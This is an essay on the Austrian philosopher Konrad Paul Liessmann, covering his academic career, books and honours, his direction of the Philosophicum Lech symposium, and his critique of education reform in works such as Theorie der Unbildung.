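# Konrad Paul Liessmann: career, work and public views

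## From Villach to the University of Vienna: career, scholarship and honours

Konrad Paul Liessmann, born on 13 April 1953 in Villach in southern Austria, is a philosopher, essayist and cultural critic who made his academic career at the University of Vienna. Most readers in the German-speaking countries know him for his polemics on education, above all *Theorie der Unbildung* (2006), an attack on the idea of the "knowledge society" that had gone through fifteen editions by the end of 2007. He has also led the Philosophicum Lech, an annual public symposium in an Alpine village, since it began in 1997. The Swiss philosopher Barbara Bleisch joined him as co-head in 2024 (Philosophicum Lech, 2024), and they still shared the post in 2026 (News.at, *Philosophicum Lech*, 2026). Liessmann often appears on Austrian and Swiss television, and he gave the opening speech of the Salzburg Festival in July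 2016.

Much of what he has written for this public concerns *Bildung*, the forming of a person through knowledge and culture. English uses "education" for both this and *Ausbildung*, but German distinguishes *Bildung*, which has no end point or particular job in view, from *Ausbildung*, the training that ends when someone can do a job. The idea of *Bildung* owes its standing largely to Wilhelm von Humboldt, the scholar and official who reorganised Prussian education around 1809. Liessmann wants to keep the word's meaning narrow. When he presented *Bildung als Provokation* (2017) at the University of Graz on 9 January 2018, to a hall that Uni Graz (2018) described as more than full, he argued that if Bildung is everything, it is also nothing, an empty husk of a concept. Uni Graz had announced the evening with a list of what people now expect education to deliver: a way out of poverty, a remedy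 for climate change, the integration of migrants, and a weapon against terrorism. Liessmann denied that it was a medicine for every social illness, and tied it to the intellectual foundations of a civilisation.

### Studies and university posts

Liessmann passed the Matura, the Austrian school-leaving examination that qualifies students for university, at the Peraugymnasium in Villach in 1971. He studied German language and literature, history and philosophy in Vienna, completing his first degree in 1976 and his doctorate in 1979. Marx was an early interest. *Karl Marx, die Thesen über Feuerbach* (1984), an article on the eleven notes in which Marx broke with the materialism of his day, appeared in a Viennese collection on philosophy and society. Liessmann's 1992 book on Marx gave his dates as 1818 to 1989, treating the collapse of the Eastern bloc as his second death. A loose sequel, *Totgesagte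 leben länger* (roughly "those pronounced dead live longer"), followed in 2015.

In 1989 he completed his Habilitation, the post-doctoral qualification that traditionally entitles scholars in German-speaking countries to teach a subject independently at a university. He became an associate professor at Vienna's Institute of Philosophy in 1995. Liessmann, later a critic of university management, was director of studies for philosophy and educational science from October 2004 to October 2008 and vice dean of the faculty that houses both subjects from 2008 to 2012.

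Liessmann received his chair late, in 2011, when he was 58. ÖAW (2015), an event sheet of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, gives its title as professor "für Methoden der Vermittlung von Philosophie und Ethik". *Vermittlung* means conveying something to others. This includes preparing future schoolteachers, since Austrian grammar schools teach philosophy (together with psychology) in their upper forms. Liessmann's work also went beyond classroom methods, as the term allows. From 2014 he also headed a postgraduate course in "philosophical practice", in which philosophers advise individuals and organisations outside the university.

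Biographies disagree about when Liessmann retired. Some give the year as 2018. Residenz Verlag's *Konrad Paul Liessmann*, his publisher's author page, lists him as a professor until 2021, and mitte.ch's *Knowledge, ignorance, half-truth*, the page for a recorded talk, also gives 2021 as the year he retired. The dates differ because he formally retired in 2018, when he turned 65, but went on teaching under a special contract until the end of 2020, which makes 2021 his first year without university duties. A press review by the Postgraduate Center der Universität Wien (2019) supports this because in October 2019 it still listed him as head of the course in philosophical practice, which, according to some accounts, he gave up in 2018. He is now professor emeritus.

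### Art, seduction and forbidden knowledge

Before he became famous for his work on education, Liessmann worked mainly on aesthetics. *Ästhetik der Verführung* (1991) is a study of Søren Kierkegaard, the Danish philosopher whose *Either/Or* (1843) contains a long fictional diary by a seducer named Johannes. Over several months, Johannes manoeuvres a young woman, Cordelia, into an engagement, brings her to break it off of her own accord, spends one night with her and loses interest. Liessmann's thesis, given in the subtitle, is that Kierkegaard constructs eroticism "aus dem Geiste der Kunst" (out of the spirit of art). On this reading, Johannes approaches seduction as an artist approaches a work. He enjoys composing it and watching himself compose, so his pleasure ends once he possesses Cordelia. His fault is that he treats a person as an artist may treat material, doing as he likes with her.

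*Ohne Mitleid* ("Without Pity"), a second book of 1991, examines distance as an aesthetic category, with constant reference to Theodor W. Adorno, the Frankfurt philosopher of modern art. The underlying idea, an old one in aesthetics, is that a spectator can enjoy on a stage what he would be obliged to stop in the street only because he holds back from taking part. Liessmann later asked for similar restraint from scientists tempted by politics.

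*Philosophie der modernen Kunst* (1993) is the most widely used of these works, a textbook that has gone through many editions and been translated into Czech, Spanish and Russian. According to the blurb on Bookbot's *Konrad Paul Liessmann*, it follows theories of art from Kant and Hegel to Adorno and the critics of modernism. In the 1820s Hegel taught that art had lost its highest task, showing a society its deepest truths, and that people now reflected on works of art they would once have revered. If he was right, these theories are more than commentary on modern art, because viewers without some idea of what art is may not know what to do with the object in front of them.

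Liessmann applied the same questions to ordinary objects. He wrote a defence of kitsch in 2002, a book on the aesthetics of everyday things in 2010, and *Der Plattenspieler*, about the record player, in 2025. In that small volume he combines his own memories of listening with a history of recorded sound from the gramophone to streaming, and asks how far technical reproduction has changed people's relation to music.

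Two of Liessmann's books deal with Friedrich Nietzsche. *Philosophie des verbotenen Wissens* (2000), "philosophy of forbidden knowledge", concerns what its subtitle calls the black sides of thinking. Philosophers had mostly assumed that truth is good for those who find it. Nietzsche doubted this, and asked how much truth a mind can bear and whether some errors are necessary for life. Liessmann was still discussing the question in September 2026, when he spent the opening evening at Lech on how much truth a human being needs, News.at reported. *Alle Lust will Ewigkeit* (2021) takes its title, "all joy wants eternity", from the midnight song in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*. The song contrasts pain, which wants to pass away, with joy, which wants to return without end. In Nietzsche's view everything is connected, so whoever wants one moment to return must also want the return of all the misery that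 led up to it.

*Lob der Grenze* ("In Praise of the Border", 2012) is the most political of Liessmann's scholarly books. Its subtitle, *Kritik der politischen Unterscheidungskraft*, adapts the title of Kant's *Critique of Judgement* and means roughly "critique of the political power to tell things apart". Liessmann starts from the premise that knowing anything means distinguishing it from something else, and that every distinction draws a line. He then defends borders against the habit of treating openness as good in itself. A border can protect as well as exclude, and it has to exist before anyone can cross it. The logical argument is hard to dispute, but the political one needs more support, since the need for some borders does not determine where a given border should run or whom a state may turn away at it.

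### The Heer edition and the newspapers

From 2002 to 2006 Liessmann led a working group of the Austrian Research Community on the Catholic historian of ideas Friedrich Heer (1916–1983). He also edited Heer's works for the publisher Böhlau. Herder's *Konrad Paul Liessmann*, the author page of a Mexican publishing house, lists both roles. Heer wrote for a large public and caused controversy among Catholics, partly with a book on the Christian roots of antisemitism. As a scholar who argued in public, he resembles Liessmann more than most philosophy professors do.

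Liessmann made his public arguments largely in columns. He wrote one for the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, the liberal-conservative Zurich daily, from 2016 to 2020, and another for the *Wiener Zeitung* from October 2020. The Zurich columns were short and meant to annoy. In one from 2018, he wrote that the barbarians of the age were at the control centres of art and science, in universities and the quality press, not on the right-wing fringe. In another, from September 2016, he described protest voters as voicing discomfort with established politics rather than choosing a programme. Elsewhere he complained that the term "right-wing populism" was applied to too many different things to explain any of them.

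Liessmann often commented on language. In July 2016 he attacked *Leichte Sprache*, a rule-bound form of German with short sentences and common words, meant for people with learning difficulties and others who read with effort. He called it an artificial product built on a list of prohibitions and thought it flattened any text it was applied to. The complaint is fair where an easy version replaces the original for readers who could have managed it. It is much weaker for readers who would otherwise have no text they could use, and advocates developed *Leichte Sprache* for those readers. In 2014 he had joined an open letter against gender-neutral spellings such as the capital I inside a word, which called for a return to "linguistic normality". The responsible minister replied that the letter sent the wrong signal.

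A later column of this kind, *Die Orte der Wissenschaft* (Liessmann, 2023), ran in the *Wiener Zeitung* and the Graz-based *Kleine Zeitung* on 11 February 2023. It begins with the Austrian science minister, who had travelled to Sweden for ideas on fighting distrust of science and wanted to bring science into schools, inns and living rooms. Taking these places literally, Liessmann replies that the education minister ought to be horrified if science is missing from schools, and that everyone has already heard enough amateur debate about vaccination in living rooms. He argues that science belongs in specialised institutions, and that a minister who cared about it would deal with the insecure contracts on which qualified university teachers spend years. He then turns to pressure on free inquiry and takes one case from each side: conservative officials in Florida who had books removed from school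 libraries, and an American college that parted with an art historian over a medieval image of Muhammad. He ends by arguing that researchers may campaign on climate change as citizens but should keep their distance as researchers, because activism weakens trust in science. He offers no evidence for that last claim, which is empirical.

The *Wiener Zeitung* stopped printing a daily edition in mid-2023. The *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* has continued to publish Liessmann since his column there ended. In an essay of 13 September 2025, for instance, he argued that protest grows more self-important as it becomes easier. Zsolnay in Vienna still publishes most of his books. The bookseller Schweitzer Online lists *Was nun?* (2025), a philosophy of crisis, as his latest book with Zsolnay.

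Newspapers and magazines also ask him for comment, regularly on university policy. In June 2026, as Austrian universities protested against budget cuts, he gave a long interview to Sichrovsky (2026), in *Philosoph Konrad Paul Liessmann*. He declined to defend the science budget as untouchable, and said universities could save on rectors' pay, press offices and administration rather than starting with courses and teachers. When Sichrovsky objected that rectors' salaries do not add up to a billion euros, Liessmann agreed and called the example perhaps only symbolic. He also wanted purely vocational degrees moved to the *Fachhochschulen*, the more practical colleges, and Sichrovsky's introduction counts teacher training among these degrees. That is in tension with the 2023 column, in which Liessmann objected to shorter teaching degrees because they would further reduce the academic content.

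### Honours

Austria gave Liessmann its State Prize for Cultural Journalism in 1996, for writing about culture for a general public. The Austrian book trade later gave him its honorary prize for tolerance in thought and action, which goes to authors who stand up for tolerance in their work and conduct. Herder dates this second prize to 2003, but *Konrad Paul Liessmann* from Traduki, a translation network for south-eastern Europe, and *Konrad Paul Liessmann* from Iztok-Zapad, a Bulgarian publisher, both give 2004. The better guess is 2003, because Herder's note seems to date from only a few years after the event, and the Bulgarian text repeats Traduki's almost word for word, so the two count as a single source.

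In 2006 a club of education and science journalists named Liessmann Austria's *Wissenschaftler des Jahres*, usually translated as "Scientist of the Year", though *Wissenschaft* also includes the humanities. The club chooses researchers for making their subject intelligible to the public, so the award does not reflect other philosophers' judgment of his research. He published *Theorie der Unbildung* the same year, when he was the most prominent academic voice on education in Austria.

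In 2010 Liessmann received the VIZE 97 prize from the Prague foundation of Dagmar and Václav Havel, the Czech playwright and former president. The prize goes to thinkers who work across disciplines and treat science as part of general culture. The foundation published a volume of his philosophical and political essays in Czech the same year. In 2016 the Vienna Medical Chamber gave him its ring of honour, named after Paul Watzlawick, the Austrian-American psychologist of communication. Die Presse's *Paul-Watzlawick-Ehrenring* (2022) says the ring has gone to leading thinkers since 2008, but this was a paid supplement, so the description is best read as the donors' own. He also holds the Austrian Cross of Honour for Science and Art, First Class, and several prizes from the cities of Vienna and Villach.

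Of Liessmann's awards, the one that recognises his scholarship is the most recent, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' Wilhelm Hartel Prize, worth 15,000 euros. According to reflecta's *Wilhelm Hartel Prize*, an entry in a directory of grants, it honours the life's work of a scholar in the humanities, social sciences or cultural studies. Uni Graz (2013) called it one of the Academy's highest distinctions when a philosopher from Graz shared it with two others. The Academy's list of winners, ÖAW's *Wilhelm Hartel-Preis*, names Liessmann as the only winner for 2024. Other accounts say 2025 because the Academy held the ceremony on 12 March of that year, the date on its invitation, ÖAW's *Verleihung der Preise der Österreichischen Akademie der Wissenschaften* (2025).

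## The Philosophicum Lech

Lech am Arlberg is a ski resort in Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost province, and has no university. In the 1990s its mayor, Ludwig Muxel, and the Vorarlberg writer Michael Köhlmeier, known to many Austrians for retelling Greek myths on the radio, came up with the idea of a philosophical gathering in the village. They thought a popular holiday resort was a good place for people to meet, and that philosophical discussion outside academic institutions deserved more recognition, according to Philosophicum Lech's *Grundsatzfragen unserer Zeit anlässlich eines bemerkenswerten Jubiläums*, a press release for the twentieth edition in 2016. The release also calls Lech a pioneer in the German-speaking countries. This is the organisers' own claim, but it has some support, since phil.cologne, one of the best-known German philosophy festivals, began only in 2013.

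Muxel and Köhlmeier asked Liessmann to choose the subject and find the speakers, probably because of his reputation at the time. He had by then written prize-winning journalism and a textbook on modern art, so he could write for lay readers and talk as an equal with the professors he would be inviting.

### From sole director to co-director

Liessmann has directed the symposium since 1997 and was its only scientific director until Bleisch joined him, a change that short biographies often leave out. Philosophicum Lech (2023), the last programme before Bleisch joined, lists him alone under concept and scientific direction. Some sources date his appointment to 1996, which may also be correct, since the first edition had to be planned before it opened in September 1997.

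Bleisch has a doctorate in philosophy, belongs to the Ethics Center of the University of Zurich and has presented *Sternstunde Philosophie*, a philosophy programme on Swiss television, since 2011, according to lit.COLOGNE's *About Barbara Bleisch*. So, like Liessmann, she already had a large audience when she came to Lech. The two call their office the *Intendanz*, a German word normally used for the management of a theatre or broadcaster. Bleisch gave the opening lecture in 2024, on disturbance as a philosophical subject, and Liessmann gave it in 2025. In 2026 they debated each other instead of giving a lecture.

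The 2026 theme was *Betreutes Denken*, "supervised thinking", a play on the German term for assisted living. Liessmann said advertising was a kind of supervision that sometimes bothers him. He also called gender-inclusive language on public radio and television patronising, with a clear educational mission, but said he would accept it immediately if there had been a democratic decision. News.at's *Der Wert von Denken und Dissens* (2026) reported that Bleisch was amazed he could get so worked up about so small a problem. The spread of the English apostrophe in German genitives annoys her, but she considers it simply wrong and does not feel supervised by it. Her distinction weakens his case, because a usage can irritate people without patronising them. Liessmann's stronger point is that a public broadcaster has an authority that ordinary speakers lack.

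They also disagreed about the decision by the Wiener Festwochen, Vienna's annual arts festival, to disinvite the American technology investor Peter Thiel. Liessmann asked why anyone should be afraid to listen to Thiel, since he could always say afterwards that he had never heard so much nonsense. Bleisch answered that a debate cannot and need not include every position, though she found public discussion still open and free on the whole. This exchange was a real change in the format, because for 26 editions the director had opened the event without a colleague of equal rank to contradict him.

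### Choosing the theme

Each edition has one theme, which the organisers announce a year ahead, and Zsolnay publishes the lectures as a book the year after the event. The first volume, on evil, appeared in 1998. A volume on money followed in 2009, and one on work, *Mut zur Faulheit* ("The Courage to Be Lazy"), in 2018. The series also includes *Neue Menschen!*, on the improvement of human beings.

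Liessmann favours themes expressed in everyday words that don't belong to any one discipline. Arlberg Insider's *Philosophicum Lech am Arlberg 2012* describes philosophers, biologists, behavioural scientists and scholars of culture meeting to discuss animals and human nature. The theme also has to relate to a current issue, as "elites and democracy" did in 2019. The title often runs counter to what most people would expect. One presented laziness as something that takes courage, and the 2025 title treated adventure as a reason to praise *Unverfügbarkeit*, the quality of things people cannot control or have at will.

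His opening essay for the 2023 edition examines one such word, "hope". Liessmann (2024), in *Alles wird gut*, begins with the Latin tag "while I breathe, I hope", which websites attribute to Cicero in a longer version that ends in love and life. He checks the letters they cite and finds a dry remark about a military emergency, in which Cicero says he kept hoping, as a sick man does, as long as Pompey was still in Italy. Liessmann then separates several kinds of hope. The "smaller hope" is everyday hope, such as that a child will pass an exam or a holiday will be restful, and even as a polite phrase it implies that nobody fully controls the future. The "greater hope", a phrase he adapts from the title of a novel by Ilse Aichinger, begins when people see no way out and hope for the improbable anyway. Beyond it is a radical hope, which Kant had in mind when he asked what a good person may hope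 for after death. Liessmann's main claim is that people have stopped believing in divine justice but have kept this absolute hope and moved it to earth, where they now expect happiness from the state, justice for the whole planet and immortality from medicine.

He then cites philosophers who distrusted hope altogether. Spinoza wanted reason to make people independent of it, Kierkegaard called those who only hope cowards, and Nietzsche thought it the worst of evils because it prolongs human torment. The essay is learned and quick, and its claim about secular hope is at least worth debating. It is less convincing where Liessmann writes that anyone who sees the slightest chance will seize it instead of hoping, since a patient who agrees to a treatment that works one time in ten does both.

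The volumes also include the speeches from the award of the symposium's essay prize. Muxel, who now chairs the association behind the symposium, wrote in his foreword that the book allows more people to take part. Liessmann edited the series alone for most of its history and now edits it with Bleisch, according to Schweitzer Online.

### Six days in September

The Philosophicum Lech now runs from Tuesday to Sunday. Philosophicum Lech (2025) is the organisers' fairly full review of that year's edition.

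Tuesday's programme is unrelated to the theme. Two panels discuss the questions "What is the situation?" and "What is to be done?" The two directors were the panellists on the first 2025 panel, which Austria's cultural radio station Ö1 later broadcast in partnership with an insurance association. Bleisch doubted that "crisis" was the right word for slow developments that people have to counteract, because it suggests something temporary. Liessmann described the morality that often prevails in public debate as "a strategy of political blackmail". According to Marte's (2026) preview, *Philosophicum Lech fragt nach der neuen Unmündigkeit*, the directors left both panels to guests in 2026, including the political scientist Claus Leggewie and the ethnologist Susanne Schröter.

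The Remus-Impulsforum, a political debate named after its sponsor, takes place on Wednesday and is followed by a literary evening. The 2025 debate, about Europe, became heated. The political scientist Ulrike Guérot called the war in Ukraine a proxy conflict, said the West had also broken treaties, and wanted a peace order that included Russia. The Swiss philosopher Katja Gentinetta considered Russia's latest provocations a serious escalation and warned against treating Putin's logic as economic when it was about power. On Thursday morning, participants can hear a conversation in a mountain restaurant at 2,350 metres or visit the Kunsthaus Bregenz, an art museum, before the official opening in the afternoon.

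The lectures run from Friday to Sunday, and there were ten in 2025. After every second lecture, the speakers talk with each other and a moderator, then take questions from the audience. The speakers come from varied fields. In 2025 a scholar of Greek literature compared Odysseus with today's "micro-adventures", which leave out the danger, and the astrophysicist Heino Falcke spoke about the universe. Carmen Possnig, a doctor in the European Space Agency's astronaut reserve who had spent 13 months at an Antarctic station, asked why people do not just send robots into space, and answered that only astronauts can convey what being there is like.

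### Köhlmeier's stories and Liessmann's readings

The literary evening is the oddest part of the programme, and Köhlmeier and Liessmann presented it for many years. Köhlmeier tells a story and Liessmann interprets it on the spot, tying it to the theme of the year. In 2025 they did this with three stories. Köhlmeier began with Oedipus, in which the attempt to escape the oracle brings about the catastrophe it foretold. Liessmann read this as a lesson about what people cannot control. Next came a Roma tale about a man caught for ever between a murderous sister and the woman who shelters him. The moon can only tell him that he must bear it. Liessmann interpreted the tale as being about whether anyone can stand living between happiness and destruction with no decision in sight.

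The last story was by Stanisław Lem, the Polish science-fiction writer. An astronaut travels at nearly the speed of light and returns 200 years later to find that nobody cares about his voyage. People honour him only because he once knew a writer whom they now revere. For Liessmann, the surprise was that they valued the poet's exploration above the technical feat. One risk of the method is that a clever interpreter can make almost any story fit almost any theme. But the method also lets people who have read no philosophy follow an argument from the first sentence, because they have just heard the evidence.

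Köhlmeier and Liessmann divide the work the same way in two joint books, *Wer hat dir gesagt, dass du nackt bist, Adam?* (2016), which takes its title from God's question in Genesis, and *Der werfe den ersten Stein* (2019), from the words of Jesus about casting the first stone. Köhlmeier retells myths and other old stories, and Liessmann adds a philosophical commentary to each. They also presented the volume on hope together at a museum in Vienna on 2 May 2024. The Kunsthistorisches Museum's *Cynicism as a moral quality* (2024) billed the event as a "philosophical-literary duet".

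In 2026 the evening went ahead without Köhlmeier. Bleisch and the Austrian novelist Raphaela Edelbauer joined Liessmann instead, which News.at called a break with tradition but gave no reason for. Edelbauer, who studied philosophy in Vienna, read from *Die echtere Wirklichkeit*, her novel about a chaotic group of philosophical terrorists, narrated by a notorious liar. The three then discussed truth. Edelbauer held that there is only one truth but many opinions about it, and Liessmann replied, citing Nietzsche, that people need illusions, not truth. The format thus changed from storytelling with commentary to a reading and a conversation, in which the author could respond to interpretations of her work. Köhlmeier does not seem to have fallen out of favour, since Muxel thanked him as the initiator at the opening the next day.

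### The Tractatus

Köhlmeier also suggested the symposium's prize for philosophical essays, the Tractatus, which shares its name with Ludwig Wittgenstein's first book. It goes to German-language works that treat philosophical questions ambitiously but accessibly, and private sponsors provide the 25,000 euros in prize money. The jury has awarded it every year since 2009, including 2020, when the pandemic forced the organisers to postpone the symposium. Liessmann chairs the jury, whose other members in 2026 were the literary scholar Daniela Strigl, the philosopher Catherine Newmark and the critic Ijoma Mangold.

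The German philosopher Maria-Sibylla Lotter won in 2026 for *Opfer* ("Victims"). She examines how people have stretched words such as "trauma" and "violence" over recent decades, with good intentions but doubtful results. She argues that a conflict with only victims and perpetrators leaves no room for ambivalence or for people to act on their own behalf. Marte (2026) reports in *Lob der Zumutung* that she said in her speech that those who trust others to cope can also expect them to put up with contradiction. Strigl praised Lotter for defending the presumption of innocence while granting that a wider idea of illness had brought many people relief.

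Much of this is close to what Liessmann says about language and protection, but the list of winners is only limited evidence that, as chairman, he rewards his own opinions. The 2025 prize went to Eva Weber-Guskar for a book on emotional AI, and the 2023 prize to Isolde Charim for a study of narcissism.

### Audience, money and doubts

The first edition met in the round hall of the Hotel Krone, according to the hotel's website. Aurora Lech's *The Philosophicum in Lech* and most other accounts put attendance at about 100, although Philosophicum Lech (2016) put it at around 150. Ten years later, more than 500 people came. The symposium outgrew the hotel, moved to a restaurant, and later met in the new church and a sports centre before the Lechwelten, a new cultural and congress centre, opened in 2024. Liessmann thinks such moves matter for the discussion, saying in Lech Zürs' *The Philosophicum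 Lech 2024 in the new Lechwelten* that "spaces create atmospheres - also for thinking".

Attendance had passed 600 by 2016, which was then the limit of the hall, and has stayed at about that level. Since then the speed of booking has been a better guide to demand. In 2019 places ran out 14 days after online registration opened, earlier than ever before, according to Philosophicum Lech. The 2025 edition was only "as good as" full. In 2026 the symposium sold out within four days of the programme's announcement, and the organisers had to turn many people away, Muxel said at the opening (Marte, 2026, *Lech ringt um die Grenzen der Mündigkeit*). The theme may well explain the jump. Referring to AI, Burtscher (2026) wrote in *Kommentar*, a column in the regional daily *Vorarlberger Nachrichten*, that a philosophical subject rarely strikes the nerve of its time so exactly.

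Sponsors and public funds cover part of the cost. In the foreword to the hope volume, Muxel thanked the car-parts company Magna as the long-standing main sponsor, then the Hilti Foundation and the architects Baumschlager Eberle, among others, and then the federal and provincial governments. The municipality is one of the organisers and the village depends on tourism, which should temper the praise that local politicians give the event each year. In 2026, Mayor Gerhard Lucian counted it among the most important meetings of its kind in the German-speaking countries.

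Doubts about the format mostly concern philosophy festivals in general. *Warkus' Welt*, a philosophy column in Spektrum, contrasts Socrates arguing in the marketplace with the festivals that now fill theatres and concert halls, and asks what philosophy gains and loses. At Lech the most likely loss is the chance to press a speaker with repeated questions, as Socrates did, because someone in a hall of 600 gets a single question after two lectures. In return, people who would never attend a seminar hear specialists at length. In 2013, for instance, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger showed the audience film of experiments on manipulating human perception and explained the ethical problems that might follow.

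Another objection concerns the setting. In 2025 the historian Valentin Groebner, one of the speakers, told an audience that had travelled to an Alpine resort for the event that tourism is inseparable from status, inequality and environmental damage. A year later Bleisch asked whether the full hall refuted the subtitle, which referred to a new pleasure in *Unmündigkeit*, Kant's word for the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. Liessmann said that supervised thinking was naturally no problem for him, since he and Bleisch were doing the supervising.

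## His criticism of education reform, and the replies

Liessmann believes schools and universities have stopped teaching independent thinking, the subject of the 2026 symposium. He makes this case in three books. He sets out the theory in *Theorie der Unbildung* (2006), applies it to classrooms and lecture halls in *Geisterstunde* (2014), and asks in *Bildung als Provokation* (2017) what an educated person would be like if any still existed.

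### Knowledge as a raw material

In the 2000s, education ministers and EU commissioners often called Europe a "knowledge society", in which knowledge was the chief resource of a continent with few raw materials. In *Theorie der Unbildung*, Liessmann (2006) denied that this society was new or had replaced industrial society. He thought industrial methods had instead spread to education, where reformers were organising knowledge the way a factory organises production.

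Liessmann's argument depends on a distinction between information and knowledge. Information is anything people can store and look up, while knowledge requires someone to understand how the pieces fit together. In a passage that the Czech reviewer Fenclová quotes, he writes that no database contains knowledge, because it only accumulates data. His opening example is the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* A contestant may need the date of a battle and then a chemical symbol, but never has to explain how one answer relates to another. Liessmann thinks much of what people know today similarly lacks any "synthesising force", so it is quick to acquire and easy to forget.

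If knowledge is a resource, institutions can treat it like any other. In *Educación, semieducación, ineducación*, a Spanish translation of the book's central chapter, Liessmann (2018) describes people producing, trading, managing and discarding knowledge. Institutions then need units to count it in. Austrian universities, for instance, have to draw up a *Wissensbilanz*, or "knowledge balance sheet", under the University Act of 2002. Anything that nobody can enter in these accounts, such as whether a student has understood Kant, gradually stops mattering. This explains the paradox in Liessmann's foreword that the more people praise the value of knowledge, the faster that value falls.

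The sociologist Nico Stehr defends the term "knowledge society", which Liessmann attacks. In *Wissenskapitalismus* (2022), Stehr considers it a serious diagnosis of the present, but he also sees knowledge societies turning into "knowledge capitalism". He attributes this change to law, in particular the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, which limits who may use knowledge. His account of how knowledge becomes a commodity is more precise than Liessmann's, and it does not depend on the loss of an ideal of education.

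### From half-education to Unbildung

The model for the book is Theodor W. Adorno's 1959 essay on *Halbbildung*, or half-education. Adorno assumed that Bildung requires certain conditions, above all leisure, and that it decays when people pursue it without those conditions. People then collect cultural goods without making them their own. Adorno saw this in grammar schools where pupils stubbornly memorised the canon, though Liessmann remarks that they did at least learn it.

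Liessmann thinks the reforms since the 1960s made half-education official. His examples are German classes that read Ulrich Plenzdorf's modern *Werther* story instead of Goethe's novel, and history lessons that were replaced by the film *Schindler's List*. These teachers were still trying to save something of Bildung by making it attractive. *Unbildung* begins when people give up Bildung as an aim. A half-educated person pretends to have read Kant, but people in a state of Unbildung see no reason to pretend. They may still know a great deal and work hard with that knowledge, so the word does not mean ignorance.

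Liessmann counts rankings, tests and the new degree structure as symptoms. He devotes a chapter on "the delusion of the ranking" to PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, run since 2000. A country's rank shows only how it did relative to others, so a school system can improve and still fall in the table. Governments nevertheless reacted to bad results with what he calls panic attacks. In his chapter on the Bologna reform, the European harmonisation of degrees begun in 1999, he puns on *Lehre* (teaching) and *Leere* (emptiness). The reform introduced bachelor's and master's stages and credit points, each of which stands for 25 to 30 hours of a student's work in any subject. Credit points fit his diagnosis well because they measure time spent rather than what the student understood.

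He is less convincing on causes. In the foreword he calls Unbildung everyone's fate and a necessary result of the "capitalisation of the mind", and he expressly denies that failed policy produced it. Yet his last chapter is called "An end to education reform", and ending reform will not fix a problem that policy didn't create.

### Competences and the education experts

In *Geisterstunde*, Liessmann discusses competence orientation, which means designing teaching around testable skills rather than a body of content. In the book's third chapter, *Kompetenter Ungeist*, Liessmann (2014) says that this broke with a tradition of several centuries and that the public hardly noticed the change.

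Goethe's ballad *Erlkönig* illustrates the difference. A father rides through the night with his son, who sees and hears the Erlking. The father tells him it is only mist and rustling leaves, but when they arrive the boy is dead. A teacher who plans by content starts from the poem. The class reads it aloud, learns that Goethe took the figure from a Danish ballad in Herder's translation, listens to Schubert's setting and argues about whether the Erlking exists outside the boy's mind. Everyone learns the eight stanzas by heart, and the test is an essay on *Erlkönig*.

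A teacher who plans by competences starts from an aim such as "pupils can tell the speakers in a literary text apart and support an interpretation with evidence". The poem suits this aim because it has four voices. Pupils mark each voice in a different colour, compare their readings in pairs and note which lines support them. In the test they get a ballad they have never seen.

Competence planning has an advantage here, since a pupil who can recite *Erlkönig* but cannot make sense of another ballad has not learned to read poetry. But under such planning, any text with several speakers could replace *Erlkönig*. Liessmann objects to this because he thinks pupils should read certain works for their own sake. Austria's standardised school-leaving examination gives his objection some support. When it was introduced at grammar schools in 2015, the written German paper offered three sets of tasks,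 only one of which had to include a literary text, so candidates could pass the paper without writing about literature.

Liessmann is closer to his opponents than his tone suggests. In *Theorie der Unbildung* he approves of Nietzsche's view that school should above all teach speaking and thinking, and admits that people would now call these competences. But he rejects the idea that pupils can acquire such abilities apart from any content. He mocks the idea that "teamwork" is a skill someone can have without a team and then use with anyone.

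*Geisterstunde der Bildung*, a friendly review on the left-wing German website NachDenkSeiten, lists other contradictions Liessmann finds in the reforms. He says ministries promise schools autonomy but then subject them to too many evaluations, and ask teachers to treat every child as an individual but measure all children against the same competences. The reviewer concedes that some critics will want an economic analysis, which is a fair point because Liessmann blames so much on capital.

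In one chapter of *Geisterstunde* (2014), Liessmann promises a "psychopathology" of the education expert. His targets include the neuroscientist Gerald Hüther and the philosopher Richard David Precht, a bestselling author and television presenter. In *Anna, die Schule und der liebe Gott* (2013), Precht argues that schools cram children with material they will hardly need, although those starting school then would not retire until 2070. He says pupils remember what they learn out of curiosity, so schools should encourage curiosity, creativity and team spirit. In an interview with Stoltenberg, published as *Prof. Dr. Richard David Precht*, he added that the knowledge society was already causing an education revolution, whether he wanted it or not.

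Liessmann replies that such proposals would reinforce the faults of the existing system, and that these experts owe their influence more to media attention than to expertise. The remark about media attention could apply to him too, and it does not answer Precht's argument. His better reply is that curiosity needs an object, and children cannot be curious about Greek myths if nobody has told them any. Both men accuse schools of turning out conformists, which Precht blames on too much subject matter and Liessmann on too little.

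### What Bildung als Provokation adds

By 2017 Liessmann's complaint had partly changed. He now objected, as in his Graz talk, that people used the word "Bildung" for everything and invoked it wherever another institution had failed. In an article on euphemism in education reform, he explains that words such as "competence" and "inclusion" make debate difficult because they present a measure as good in itself, so anyone who criticises it looks malicious (Liessmann, 2018). This is a useful warning, although "Bildung" has the same effect in his own writing.

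Liessmann also answers a charge of snobbery in the foreword to *Bildung als Provokation* (2017). He connects Bildung with knowing how little one knows, and calls the conceit of self-satisfied elites a mark of Unbildung. Carmen Sippl (2017), who reviewed the book for an Austrian teacher-training college, noticed with some pain that he wrote about the educated person in the past tense and the subjunctive.

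He sets out his own ideal of education most clearly in a later essay of the same title. In *Zur Zukunft der Bildung*, the volume's editor, Großmann (2025), writes that Liessmann wants an idea of education that begins with human beings instead of technology. Liessmann considers literature important to such an education because reading can change people in ways nobody can quantify. He also wants to balance aesthetic cultivation with scientific rationality, an aim he takes from the Enlightenment philosopher Moses Mendelssohn.

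### What schools are for

Liessmann likes to recall that "school" comes from the Greek *scholé*, a pause from work. He accepts that people need places to train for jobs, but wants school to be somewhere pupils can practise exact thinking without having to ask what it is good for. He also complains that society expects schools to replace broken families, prevent drug use and integrate migrants. His view is not entirely consistent, because he too gives schools a large social task. In a December 2019 foreword to a book by the Viennese teacher Susanne Wiesinger, he called school the only place so far where people of different origins and beliefs can learn to agree on a common life.

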